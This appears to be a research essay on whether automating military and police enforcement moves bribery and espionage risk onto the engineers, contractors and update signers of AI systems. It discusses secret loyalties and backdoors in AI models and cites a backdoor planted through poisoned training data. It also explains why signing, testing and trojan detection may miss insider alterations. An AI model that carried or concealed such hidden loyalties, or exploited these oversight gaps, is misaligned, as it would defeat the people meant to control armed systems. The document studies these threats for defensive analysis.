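# Engineers, contractors and update signers as targets of espionage and bribery when enforcement is automated

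## Why would automating enforcement move bribery from soldiers to engineers?

Rulers have always had to worry that an enemy would bribe their soldiers, and automation may move that worry to engineers. Governments enforce their laws and orders through soldiers, police officers, guards and informers, and a ruler whom they stop obeying has little else to rely on. These people are the ruler's enforcers, a term that also covers machines that apply force or surveillance for a ruler or state. So far, machines have mostly helped human enforcers. An automated force would be a military or police system that enforces laws and orders with few people or none. Its behaviour would depend on a technical workforce: the engineers, testers, maintenance crews and contractors who train its software, maintain it and sign its updates (a device checks the signature before installing an update).

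The worry is an example of the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a job to an agent, who has his own interests and knows more than the principal about what he is doing. A homeowner who cannot see under her new roof has this problem with her roofer, but a dictator has a more severe version with his palace guards, because they are armed and he cannot always watch them. Principals respond with pay, supervision and punishment, but these all take resources, and supervisors are also agents with their own interests.

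Enforcers can restrain a ruler by refusing to act. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), an essay on how people might lose influence over institutions as AI replaces them, argues that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which its forces come, because those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. A unit or a single officer may also refuse a particular order. Such refusals are bad for the ruler but often good for everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, calls human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders "a crucial check on power".

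Enforcers can also fail a ruler by serving someone else. A smuggler pays a border guard to look away, or a foreign intelligence service recruits an officer who stays at his post and reports to both sides. This is harder to detect than refusal, because a bought soldier looks loyal until the ruler needs him.

In a 2016 post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, the security scholar Heather Roff explained why a leader might want to replace human enforcers with machines. She began from the theory that leaders stay in power by rewarding a winning coalition, the supporters whose backing they need. Human enforcers expect a share of the rewards, and she called them "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle". A leader with autonomous weapons, linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity, would not have to reward enforcers or fear their displeasure. He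 might even frighten his coalition into line instead of rewarding it.

### The argument in steps

If the machines cannot be bought, an enemy will look for someone who can. The argument runs as follows.

1. A machine cannot take money. It has no debts and no ambitions, so a briber has nothing to offer it. This is a fact about the weapons and surveillance systems now in service and a prediction about more capable ones.
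2. People set what the machine does. They choose its training data, write its instructions, test it and approve the software that later replaces the old. This too is a fact today. Whether it remains one depends on how much of AI development people hand over to AI.
3. These people are few beside the soldiers and police whom the machines replace. For a single weapon or camera network this is easy to accept. For a whole army or police force it is a prediction, since no state has automated one.
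4. One of these people can affect many machines, because machines of the same type run the same software. That is a fact about software in general. How much one person can change without a colleague noticing differs from one organisation to the next.
5. An enemy who wants to weaken or capture the force should therefore spend its money and its recruiters' time on the technical workforce. This is a prediction, and the step that needs evidence most.

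A machine that nobody can bribe may still be corruptible. The US government defines insider risk as the danger that someone with authorised access will use it, wittingly or not, to harm national security. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies that definition to software. A model working inside a government agency may have goals its developers did not intend, and the paper argues that the resulting risk can look just like the risk from a disloyal employee. Such a model can be a threat without being bribed. An enemy may also deceive a machine or break into it. The argument that automation moves bribery from soldiers to engineers therefore depends only on the narrower claim that cash and flattery do not work on machines.

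The small number of engineers matters because each one can affect a large share of an automated force. Let *p* be the chance that an approach to one person succeeds and stays hidden, and let *s* be the share of the force that person can affect. The enemy's expected gain from each approach is then *p* × *s* of the force. In an army of 100,000, an ordinary soldier is 1/100,000 of the total, so an even chance of turning him gives an expected gain of five millionths of the army. If an engineer's change would reach a tenth of an automated force of the same strength, approaching her gives a larger expected gain once the chance of success passes 1 in 20,000. The figures are invented, but they show that the argument can hold even if engineers are much harder to turn than soldiers, provided they are less than ten thousand times harder.

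Comparing an engineer with an ordinary soldier makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a bribed general can bring over many soldiers. But the general still has to persuade them to follow. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview about the Forethought study, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book on military coups holds that plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. Each subordinate still makes a choice, even if it is only to do nothing. A machine that accepts an altered update makes no such choice. An enemy would not need every machine, either. Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated force could be enough for a coup if the other nine tenths were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

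He is less sure that anyone could reach even a tenth. In the same interview, he says a real military would run hundreds of different AI systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment, and contractors would review the designs. One engineer's share of that force might be small. According to the Forethought study, however, if a single AI developer is far ahead of the rest, its systems may design most of the weapons and reuse the same software, with the same flaws, across them. So *s* depends on how a state buys its machines as well as on who works on them.

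### Who has made which part of it

The argument has no single author. Its parts are scattered over several works, most of which are worried about something else.

Roff makes the opening claim, but she only compares the machine with the soldier it replaces and does not ask who programs it. A reader raises that question in a comment beneath her post. The commenter imagines riot-control robots that still need remote operators. These operators would be fewer than the police they replaced, easier to monitor through digital records, and gathered in a few buildings where a handful of armed loyalists could manage them. The commenter ends by noting the "really difficult challenges for oversight of the programming of very powerful AI systems". The commenter does not mention bribery, but there may be a halfway stage like this in which remote operators are the obvious target, long before engineers are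 the only people left to corrupt.

Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not "engage in corruption" or build power bases of their own, which is one reason governments will want them. They worry about citizens, because a security apparatus made of machines would lose the discretion to refuse orders, and protest would lose much of its force as a result. But someone has to control the systems, and in their account of the state they do not discuss who that would be or what an enemy might offer them.

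In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the decisions that very rapid AI progress would force on the world, MacAskill and Moorhouse list ways someone might take over an AI-controlled military: political subversion, backdoors, cyber-warfare and "instructions inserted by insiders". They say the danger might come from a country's enemies, from "people at the companies building the military" or from those already in power. They therefore recognise that a few of the people who set the machines' behaviour could redirect an army. But they treat company staff and foreign enemies as separate sources of danger, and do not suggest that an enemy might hire the staff. When they explain what an enemy would find attractive, they discuss cyber-attack, which gives the attacker the victim's weapons.

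The Forethought study comes closest to making the whole argument. It describes three developments that would make a coup easier: AI systems openly loyal to a single leader, a few people's exclusive access to the most powerful AI, and secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one party's interests over those it appears to serve. Davidson and his co-authors think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to want one, though someone could also insert it for a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary. "The most significant threat comes from insiders, especially senior executives", they write. But when they discuss security against foreign adversaries, they describe hacking. The argument about bribery depends on a case between these two, in which a foreign service recruits a mid-level engineer.

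Asked in the AXRP interview who inside a company would be best placed to plant a secret loyalty, Davidson names the staff who do post-training, the late stage of training that gives a model its character and goals. They could "insert an extra stage at the end that isn't reported". A plot would be more likely to succeed with help from the team that tests for secret loyalties, although the post-training staff might manage alone if they could read the testers' code. He also supposes that armed forces will worry about Chinese spies inside AI companies. He and his interviewer both admit that they do not know exactly how those companies are organised, so this is informed guesswork about which roles matter.

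The first four steps thus come from existing work of some kind. The last step, in which the enemy's recruiters turn from soldiers to engineers, is an inference from that work.

### What the enemy would be buying

An enemy who has won over an engineer can ask her to leak information or to alter the machines. She might leak a design, a list of known faults, or the model weights (the numbers set by training that determine how an AI model behaves). The enemy may then know how to copy or defeat the ruler's machines, but they still obey the ruler, whereas machines she has altered may not obey him at all.

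Security specialists class leaks as breaches of confidentiality and alterations as breaches of integrity, and they have given more attention to confidentiality. The think tank RAND published an influential study on protecting model weights from theft, and RAND (2026) extends its framework to protecting algorithms. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that integrity gets too little attention given its implications for national security. Banerjee, who writes for the institute's newsletter on computing policy, divides alterations into sabotage, which damages a system, and subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. He knows of very few successful acts of sabotage, which he says may be because the best ones go undiscovered and victims prefer to keep quiet. The lack of known cases could also mean that such attacks are rare.

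Forethought judged in 2025 that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system without anyone noticing would be very difficult, since it takes a good deal of technical work. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that researchers can already train simple versions into open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. These versions escape black-box audits, in which the examiner sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The two findings are compatible because one person can retrain an open-weight model alone, while many people work on a leading company's model. An enemy would value an insider at such a company because the difficulty lies in getting past the other people.

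Outsiders can sometimes tamper with a model without an insider's help. According to IAPS, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by leaving malicious text in public code repositories that its developers used for training. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules. An enemy will compare the price of bribing an engineer with the price of such an attack. If outsiders can alter the machines cheaply, bribery will not move to engineers and may become less common.

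### Three kinds of corrupter

The threat depends on who is trying to corrupt the engineer. A foreign intelligence service has a state's budget and can wait for years. It may want leaks in peacetime and a change to the system that takes effect only in war. It can appeal to an engineer's politics or family ties as well as offer money, so "bribery" is often too narrow a word for what it does. Evidence about how these services corrupt people comes mainly from espionage prosecutions, which cover only the spies who were caught.

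A criminal buyer wants something he can use or sell soon, such as a gap in a camera network along a smuggling route or the login of someone who can create one. He does not care who governs the country. Writers on AI-enabled coups say little about him, though he would fit the broad definition of a possible hidden master in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which includes any identifiable actor with the resources and the motive. The evidence on such buyers comes from commercial bribery cases, where the sums are often on record and the buyer did not need a government's backing.

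Forethought most fears corruption by the workers' own superiors, who need not pay anybody. An executive or minister can order the change, promote the engineer who makes it, dismiss the one who objects, and relax the rules that would have exposed it. Espionage files contain little about this because an order from above looks like ordinary work. The position paper on secret loyalties mentions a widely used AI model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is suggestive but does not prove that anyone ordered the behavior.

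Engineers also take over the soldier's role as people who might refuse a superior's orders. A ruler who makes his engineers perfectly obedient to protect them from foreign recruiters also removes some of the last people who could refuse him. He may not need them for long, either. In a sequence Forethought describes, a chief executive first replaces his staff with AI systems that obey only him, then has those systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on until it reaches the military. By then an outside briber would have hardly any engineers left to approach, and the danger would come from the chief executive.

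Reasoning alone can only partly answer whether bribery would move to the technical workforce, because the answer depends on how people behave. Foreign recruiters and corrupt buyers have already approached engineers and contractors with access to weapons and secrets. Those cases should show how often such people give in, and whether those who do will alter a system or only talk about it. Employers and governments have also tried vetting these workers, monitoring them and dividing their authority, and researchers can examine the results. The hardest question is how the smaller number of people affects the total risk. A ruler can watch two hundred engineers far more closely than two hundred thousand soldiers, but he can tolerate far fewer mistakes about them.

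## Who can change what an automated force does?

How many machines an engineer can affect, and whether a colleague would notice, depend on her role in getting new software from the developer to the machines. Suppose a government operates 2,000 patrol drones of one type, all running the same AI model to detect people and vehicles in the camera feed. The manufacturer is about to release a version that also recognises a kind of truck the old one missed.

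### From the first photograph to the last drone

Staff or contractors first collect and label photographs of the truck, which machine-learning engineers use to train the model. These engineers probably started from an existing model. According to Google (2025), which helped release a tool for signing AI models, one team usually trains a large general-purpose model, a second adapts it to a particular task, and the result goes into a product. The teams may work for different companies, so the drone manufacturer may depend on trainers it has never met or vetted.

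Testers try the new version on recorded images and in flight. Build engineers package it with the rest of the drone's software, an official approves the package, and a signer adds the signature that the drones check for. The organisation that runs the fleet then puts the package on a server for the drones to download, or its technicians load it by hand. Mechanics maintain the drones after that.

How much one person can do alone depends on how the organisation has divided these jobs. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) describes a design for updating connected devices. The person who writes an update has no permission to upload it to the server or start the installation. She has to pass it to the device operator, who runs the fleet and decides whether to install it.

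The table divides the work on the 2,000 drones in a similar way. Its entries are inferences from published designs, and a real programme could differ on any of them.

| Stage | Who does the work | What one person could change alone | Who would normally notice | Drones affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Camera crews, labellers, outside data suppliers | The images and labels she handles | Staff who check data quality | Up to 2,000, if her images influence the model |
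| Training | Machine-learning engineers | The examples and settings from which the model learns | Colleagues who review the training records; testers | 2,000 |
| Testing | Test engineers | What the tests cover and what the results say | A second test team, or the customer's own testers | 2,000, if the model already has a fault to hide |
| Software build | Build engineers | The files that go into the package | Anyone who compares the package with the version that passed the tests | 2,000 |
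| Approval | Programme manager or government official | Whether and when the update goes out | Fellow approvers; auditors | 2,000, if someone else has altered the file |
| Signing | Holder of the signing key | Which file gets a valid signature | A second signer; auditors who read the signing log | 2,000, plus any other machines that accept the same key |
| Distribution | Server staff | Which drones get the update, and when | The fleet operator, who can see which version each drone runs | Up to 2,000, but only by holding back an update |
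| Installation | Unit technicians | Whether a particular drone gets the update | The fleet operator | A few dozen |
| Field maintenance | Mechanics, manufacturer's representatives | Parts and settings on the drones in her care | Other mechanics; the next inspection | A few dozen |

Anyone who handles an update before the signer approves it may be able to affect the whole fleet. After approval, a person can usually affect only the drones within her reach, because each drone rejects a file that has been changed since then. Server staff can still do wider harm by withholding a repair, which leaves every drone with a fault the enemy may know about.

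A bribed tester cannot put anything into the model, but she can help an enemy who has also recruited a trainer. If she finds a weakness in the drones that came from an honest mistake, she can also leave it out of her report and sell it. A build engineer can swap the model, but a colleague can catch her by comparing the package with the version that passed the tests. The same comparison would not catch a trainer, because she altered the model before it was tested.

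The American F-35 fighter uses such a process. It has a pilot aboard, so it is not an automated force, but it depends on mission data files that specialists revise as threats change. According to *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership*, an article on the aircraft's website, this data enables aircraft and pilots to sense, identify, locate and counter threats. Shephard Media's *Australian, UK F-35 Reprogramming Lab opens* describes a laboratory in Florida that develops, verifies, validates and issues the files for Australian and British aircraft. Someone then loads them onto each aircraft from a portable hard drive before it flies. The laboratory does several of the jobs in the table, so anyone able to alter a file may work beside the people who are supposed to notice the change.

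Testers also need the right equipment, because a tester who lacks the means to find an accidental fault is unlikely to find a deliberate one. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon's office for operational testing has pressed for the American laboratory to be able to test its files under realistic threat scenarios. In its report for fiscal year 2021, the office was still concerned about whether test facilities and resources would be available for a major F-35 upgrade.

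### How a drone checks an update

The drones can check where an update came from and whether anyone has changed it, but not whether it is a good one. The check relies on a pair of mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key.

1. **Hash.** A program computes a short fingerprint of the update file *m*, written *h* = H(*m*). With SHA-256, a common method, *h* is 256 bits long however large the file is, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different *h*. An AI model usually consists of several files. NVIDIA, the chip company, signs its models in a format that lists the hash of each file and puts one signature over the whole bundle, so that nobody can replace the weights and leave the rest intact.
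2. **Signature.** The signer combines the hash with the private key *k*, which only she or her organisation holds, to produce a signature σ = Sign(*k*, *h*). In a bulletin for the US standards agency NIST, Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018), in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, say that she should first confirm the identity of the developer who submitted the file and his authority to request a signature. She may also check that the code is trustworthy, and a second person may have to approve.
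3. **Public key.** The manufacturer has already stored the matching public key *K* in every drone. Anyone can use *K* to check a signature, but nobody can feasibly use it to make one.
4. **Check before installation.** The drone computes the hash *h′* of the file it has received and runs Verify(*K*, *h′*, σ). The answer is yes only if the signature came from *k* and belongs to exactly this file. The drone also checks that the signer has permission to make this kind of update and that the update is meant for this type of machine. When it restarts, a small start-up program checks the file again before running it. If the file fails, Moran and colleagues require the start-up program to find another valid version, either in the drone's memory or from outside.
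5. **Block on older versions.** Each update carries a sequence number, and the drone refuses one whose number is lower than that of the version it is running. Old versions still have valid signatures, so without this rule an enemy could reinstall one with a weakness that the manufacturer had since repaired.

Somebody also has to decide which public keys go into the drones. Moran and colleagues call this role the trust provisioning authority and expect the manufacturer to fill it in most cases. A person who could add her own public key would not need the signer's help, because the drones would accept files she signed herself. She takes no part in an ordinary update, so she is not in the table, but she could change what the drones do as much as anyone listed there.

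A valid signature proves that someone in control of the private key approved the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not prove that the file is harmless, that the signer was honest, or that she was the one who used the key, since a thief may have copied it. Cooper and colleagues list the signing of malicious code as a separate threat from the theft of keys. Moran and colleagues describe an update as "authorized remote code execution", meaning that it lets someone elsewhere run instructions on a machine set up to accept them. If a bribed trainer gets her altered model to the signer and the signer approves it, the signature then protects the alteration from tampering on the way to the drones.

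Google recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever the model moves from one team to the next. This would detect tampering between stages, such as while the model sat in a shared repository. Google also recommends recording every signature in a public log, where outsiders can spot one that should not exist. An army would be unlikely to publish such a log but could keep one for its own auditors. Google says the guarantee holds "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised", so it would not cover a bribed trainer working inside that infrastructure.

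IAPS explains why signing is hard to extend to training itself. An inspector can compare a finished model with the recorded hash of the approved one, but weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Developers could save a snapshot at every step, along with the data that produced it, but this would require an enormous amount of storage. An auditor could instead repeat the whole training run to see whether it produces the same model. Currently, running the same training twice does not reliably give the same weights, and IAPS lists repeatable training as a subject for research.

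### Why a signer may approve an altered model in good faith

A reviewer of ordinary software can compare a programmer's new lines with the old ones, and an instruction to ignore vehicles with a certain marking would look odd. Reviewers still miss things, especially when a saboteur disguises them as mistakes. A model's weights are harder to review because they are millions or billions of numbers, and no single one of them means "ignore this truck". Training can change most of them at once, so a signer who compares the old weights with the new will find differences almost everywhere, even after an honest update. Google's description of a model as an "uninspectable collection of weights" is a little too strong, since specialists do have ways of inspecting weights, but it is close to the truth for a signer who has to approve a file the same day.

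The update signer has to rely on tests, which show how the model behaves on the inputs the testers thought of. IAPS gives the example of a drone that works normally until it sees a particular visual marker on the battlefield and then fails to engage the target. It will pass every test in which the marker does not appear, so a signer who follows all her instructions can still approve it.

IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, paid for several years of research into detecting such hidden behaviours, which researchers call trojans or backdoors, through a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Research teams wrote detection programs, and government testers ran them on a mixture of clean and altered models that the teams had never seen. Some programs looked for statistical oddities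 in the weights without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models when the examiner had reference models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large ones. Other programs worked backwards to find the input that set off the hidden behaviour. These were arguably the most successful, particularly as the models grew, but they needed far more computing power.

Neither approach solved the problem for large language models. These models accept so many possible inputs that Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete. Methods that worked on images often failed on language. Removing a trojan was harder than finding one, because the researchers could weaken it but could not be certain that the model was clean.

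These results are less discouraging for simple drones than for the systems that may come later. A recognition model small enough to run on a drone resembles the models on which weight inspection worked best, and the manufacturer may have earlier versions to compare it with. Inspection would be much harder if a force's machines used a large language model to decide whom to stop or follow.

TrojAI also found that training without sabotage can leave weaknesses like those a saboteur would plant. For instance, a model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass to identify cows. An inspector who finds that the drones overlook a truck in certain conditions cannot tell from the weakness alone whether anyone intended it. This uncertainty gives a bribed trainer an excuse and leaves honest trainers with reason to fear a false accusation.

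Inspectors can look at the training data instead of the weights, but IAPS doubts that this will be enough. Training sets for the largest models contain trillions of words and word fragments, so even a very accurate filter lets some altered material through. IAPS also cites an experiment in which a language model acting as inspector had exact information about how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced, and still failed to filter out the altered examples. The manufacturer's photographs of one truck are far fewer, and a patient colleague could look through all of them. The underlying general-purpose model is harder to check, since the manufacturer may never see its training data.

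All this shows that undetected alteration is possible, but not that it is common. Reese and colleagues report that applying TrojAI's detection methods to models in public repositories revealed no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. That is mildly reassuring about public models, but a foreign service that had bribed a weapons engineer would have no reason to publish the altered model.

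### Which changes need someone on the inside

According to IAPS, whether an outsider could alter a model without an insider's help depends mostly on the stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns from vast amounts of material, much of it from the public internet. An outsider can plant text there, as Pliny the Liberator did, but can't control whether it will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. In post-training, the developer mostly uses private data, so an attacker generally needs inside access, though some of the data is public and some comes from users' reactions to the model.

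An insider can also read the filters and find out what they miss. Outsiders have the most trouble tampering with post-training data, but IAPS suspects that developers check it less carefully than material from the internet, because they expect attacks from strangers and may underestimate the threat from their own staff.

Some changes are hard to hide, even for an insider. If she damages the weights directly to make the model less capable, its error rate usually rises suddenly, and colleagues can see this by comparing the model with saved copies. If she replaces the whole model with one she trained elsewhere, it will have the wrong hash. The hardest insider to catch is one whose job is to change the model's behaviour, because everyone expects her to change it.

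The table has no row for an executive, who could act through several of its rows by giving orders. Junior researchers and engineers lack that authority, but IAPS points out that they handle the training data and weights directly and attract less notice inside the company. A foreign recruiter who cannot reach an executive may therefore find a junior engineer nearly as useful, at least where an engineer's work goes into the model without much review.

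### How many people is that?

The answer depends heavily on whom one counts. In an early online debate about robot armies, one participant assumed that building such an army would take as many people as Microsoft and Boeing then employed, 97,811 and 171,700. The total of 269,511 was 0.22% of the 120 million Americans fit for military service. That comparison makes some sense for the participant's question, which was how many people might resist a robot army. But most of those 120 million were never soldiers, so machines could not replace them as enforcers. The same total is about 21% of the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the US armed forces, or about 41% if it is doubled to allow for maintenance and logistics, as the participant suggested.

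By this estimate, automation would leave an enemy with between a fifth and two fifths as many people to approach as before. The figures are crude, since much of what Microsoft and Boeing make has nothing to do with weapons. Removing the pilot from an aircraft can also still leave a large crew on the ground. The US Air Force once calculated that keeping a single Predator, an early armed drone, in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, while an F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 per mission. This doesn't show that drones need more people per hour of flight, because a fighter's mission lasts only a few hours.

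Most of that crew could not change how a fleet behaves, and the F-35 program suggests that far fewer people could. Wright (2010), a public-affairs writer for the Air Force, reported that the squadron behind the aircraft's American mission data had 32 technicians and engineers and would grow to 130. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *513th Electronic Warfare Squadron Emblem*, a page of squadron history, says the squadron leads the laboratory that develops, tests and fields mission data for the F-35s of the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. A sister unit for allied countries had 24 staff and planned to reach about 100, according to Air Force Reserve Command. AviationPros' *United Kingdom, Australia Open F-35 Lab at Eglin AFB* reports that the British and Australian laboratory has more than 100 people. Some of these figures are old and some may overlap, but they all suggest that about a hundred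 people can write the mission data for a large fleet.

Some steps involve even fewer people. When a Navy and Air Force team quickly produced an F-35 mission data file in 2024, NAVAIR (2024), the US Navy's aviation command, credited one named person with ensuring the encryption and packaging of the files. He may have had colleagues who checked his work, so the credit doesn't show that he controlled the step alone. But encryption and packaging come near the end of the process, when a person handles the finished product and there is little time left for anyone to notice a change. The number of people who can approve a signature may also be very small, as Cooper and colleagues mention "two or more".

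Anduril, an American maker of drones, surveillance towers and other autonomous systems, shows a similar gap in size between the company and the team. Mathews (2024) reported in *Fortune* that it had more than 3,500 employees. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anduril Industries have?* (2026) estimates that it had about 10,820 by June 2026, though this figure comes from a data vendor and not from the company. Bloomberg Government's *Anduril To Double Size of Space Unit With Defense Acquisition* (2026) reports that one business unit, which uses AI to track and defend satellites, had around 120 people in March 2026 and was about to gain 130 more through an acquisition. Before the acquisition, the unit made up roughly 1% of the company, and some of its 120 people would have neither trained models nor signed updates.

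Contractors work at several points in these programmes. The allied F-35 unit's first 24 staff were all civilian employees or contractors, and the British and Australian laboratory mixes military personnel with employees of Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, and of other firms. Aviation Today (2023) describes a contract under which the defence company BAE Systems would supply engineering support for the threat simulators in the laboratories' test facilities. These simulators help show whether a mission data file works, so an outside firm works on equipment that might reveal an alteration. The published figures are too incomplete to calculate the overall share of contractors. The American squadron planned in 2010 to draw half its members from the Air Force and half from the Navy and Marines, which suggests that the share varies widely even among teams doing the same job.

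A state with many kinds of machines would need many such teams. Suppose it ran 300 AI systems, in line with Davidson's guess of hundreds, and each had 130 people working on its software. That would be 39,000 people, or 3% of the present active-duty force, and each could affect only one system. An enemy would then have to bribe people in dozens of teams to disable a tenth of the force. But if all 300 systems were built on one company's general-purpose model, the people who train that model, possibly as few as several hundred, might be able to affect every system.

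## How often do defence engineers and contractors turn spy?

How often people in similar jobs have turned spy gives some indication of whether an enemy could buy one of those several hundred people. The Pentagon set up a research centre on the subject in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for the Soviet Union for nearly two decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report for that centre, examined 209 Americans who had spied or tried to.

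The cases come from newspapers, biographies, court papers and other open sources. Many of the 209 were convicted spies, but Herbig also included people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and people who defected, died or received immunity despite clear evidence against them. She grouped them by the year they began spying, which may be long before their arrest.

| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
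|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Uniformed military | 50% | 47% | 24% |
| Civil servants | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Contractors | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| Jobs unrelated to espionage | 16% | 20% | 30% |
| No security clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Volunteers | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Stopped before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Unpaid, where payment is known | 35% | 60% | 68% |

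A security clearance is a government's formal finding that a person may be trusted with classified information. Volunteers offered to spy, while recruits responded to an approach from a foreign intelligence service, a friend or a relative.

### From soldiers to civilians

The military share halved after 1990. Automation is supposed to bring a similar change, but this one happened before any state had automated its forces, so it must have other causes. Herbig's table shows that 76% of the recent group were civilians of all kinds, although her executive summary describes three-quarters of the group as civil servants. There were about as many contractors as civil servants. The largest group of civilians, which included a truck driver, a car dealer and a taekwondo instructor, had jobs with no obvious connection to secrets.

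Contractors' share of spies nearly doubled even though fewer of them began spying each year. Eight began in the 1980s and 14 in the 26 years from 1990, so the pace fell from almost one a year to about one every two years. Their share rose because spying by soldiers and sailors fell much further, from 35 people in the 1980s to 16 in the later period. Many of the 35 were young enlisted men who wanted money and usually failed to get it. The armed forces also shrank after the Cold War, while the government hired many more contractors after the attacks of September 2001, so the contractors' share may have risen simply because there were more contractors.

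Prosecutors also began to treat more kinds of offence as espionage. Of the 67 people in the recent group, 15 had only acted as unregistered agents of a foreign government or broken export laws, and seven had given secrets to journalists or other Americans. At most 14 of the remaining 45 (31%) were in uniform, still well below the 47% in the 1980s. So the wider definition explains only part of the shift towards civilians.

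Herbig's tables have no separate category for engineers, and the nearest is "scientific/professional", which made up 26% of spies before 1980, 16% in the 1980s and 27% afterwards. Another 16% of the most recent group had general or technical jobs. The share working in communications and intelligence fell from 37% in the first period to 18% in the last. Technically trained people were therefore among America's spies in all three periods, but their share did not rise steadily.

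The 29 recent spies without a clearance are still relevant to a workforce that handles secrets. According to Herbig's list, 16 of them passed on material that was unclassified or subject only to export controls. Six others had once had access and relied on their memories or on documents they had kept. One of the six was a retired Lockheed engineer who had taken papers on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programmes. Five more worked with a partner or relative who had access or remembered secrets from an earlier job. An engineer who leaves an automated force can likewise sell what she remembers of its faults, although she can no longer change its software.

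### Who made the first move, and why

Of the 66 recent American spies whose route into spying is known, 39 volunteered, friends recruited eight, and family members recruited three. Herbig attributes the other 16, about a quarter, to recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. The argument about bribery rests on this last route, in which a foreign recruiter picks out an engineer and makes her an offer. The figure of 16 may be too high, because Herbig counts a retired Navy submariner as a recruit although his supposed Russian contact was the FBI. An enemy of an automated force might do quite well by waiting for an unhappy engineer to get in touch.

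Money was the main motive for 37% of the recent group, down from 63% in the 1980s. Divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States, were the main motive for 35%, disgruntlement at work for 15% and the wish to please someone for 10%. Coercion was nobody's main motive, though it played some part in two cases.

The motives overlapped more than these percentages suggest. Two-thirds of the recent group had several, and only seven people spied for money alone. Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people, or 55%. Herbig's summary gives this figure as 28%, but that is money's share of all the motives she recorded. Her coders had to infer motives from press reports and court documents, so neither figure is exact. Still, a safeguard against bribery that looked only for greed would miss a large part of the problem.

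The rise in unpaid spying, to 68%, is weak evidence that bribes hardly matter any more. Investigators stopped about half of all the unpaid spies since 1947 before they had delivered anything, and some of these spies had certainly hoped for money. Another quarter acted out of conviction and did not ask for any.

Those who were paid received little by a government's standards. Payment information is known for 50 of the recent group, of whom 16 received something: four got less than $10,000, nine got between $10,000 and $100,000, and three got more than that but less than $1 million. A state would gladly pay far more to cripple an enemy's drones. The figures cover only people who accepted, so they don't show that a typical engineer would sell out for $50,000.

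About a third of the 209 reportedly had trouble with debt before they began spying, and for 8% an immediate financial crisis seems to have set off the decision. An equal share had a conflict at work or with another person. Herbig has no comparison group of honest employees, many of whom also have debts and quarrels, so her figures cannot show how much either raises the risk.

### A rate for contractors

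Whether fourteen contractors in 26 years is a small number depends on how many had the chance to spy. A reasonable round figure is one million, based on counts of people eligible for a clearance published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gives figures that add up to 1,171,425 contractors in October 2010 and 1,076,841 a year later. The total was 923,986 in October 2015 (*2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*) and had recovered to 1,030,280 by October 2019 (*Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, 2020).

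One person working for one year is a person-year, so a million contractors over 26 years make 26 million person-years. The rate of known spying is then

14 ÷ 26,000,000 ≈ 0.54 per million person-years.

If an automated force depends on 1,000 technical workers for 20 years, that is 20,000 person-years. At the same rate, we would expect 0.011 known spies, or about one known case for every hundred such workforces.

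The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **The number of contractors was about one million throughout.** Nobody can check this for most of the period. Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* notes that the government's 2012 tally was only the third ever made. If the average since 1990 was really half a million, the rate doubles.
- **The official categories are right.** In 2015 ODNI could not class about 317,000 cleared people as either government staff or contractors. Some must have been contractors, which would lower the rate slightly.
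- **All 14 spies had clearances.** Some may not have, since Herbig's cases include people who worked with restricted but unclassified technology. Removing them would also lower the rate.
- **Fourteen is close to the long-run average.** With so few cases, chance matters. A true average of anything from about 8 to 23 could easily have produced 14, which puts the rate between 0.3 and 0.9 per million.
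- **Each person's risk is separate and stays the same from year to year.** Herbig's cases include friends and relatives who recruited each other, so real spies sometimes come in clusters.
- **The engineers resemble the average cleared contractor.** This is the weakest assumption, because a foreign service has much more reason to pursue someone who can alter a fleet of drones than someone who maintains an office network.

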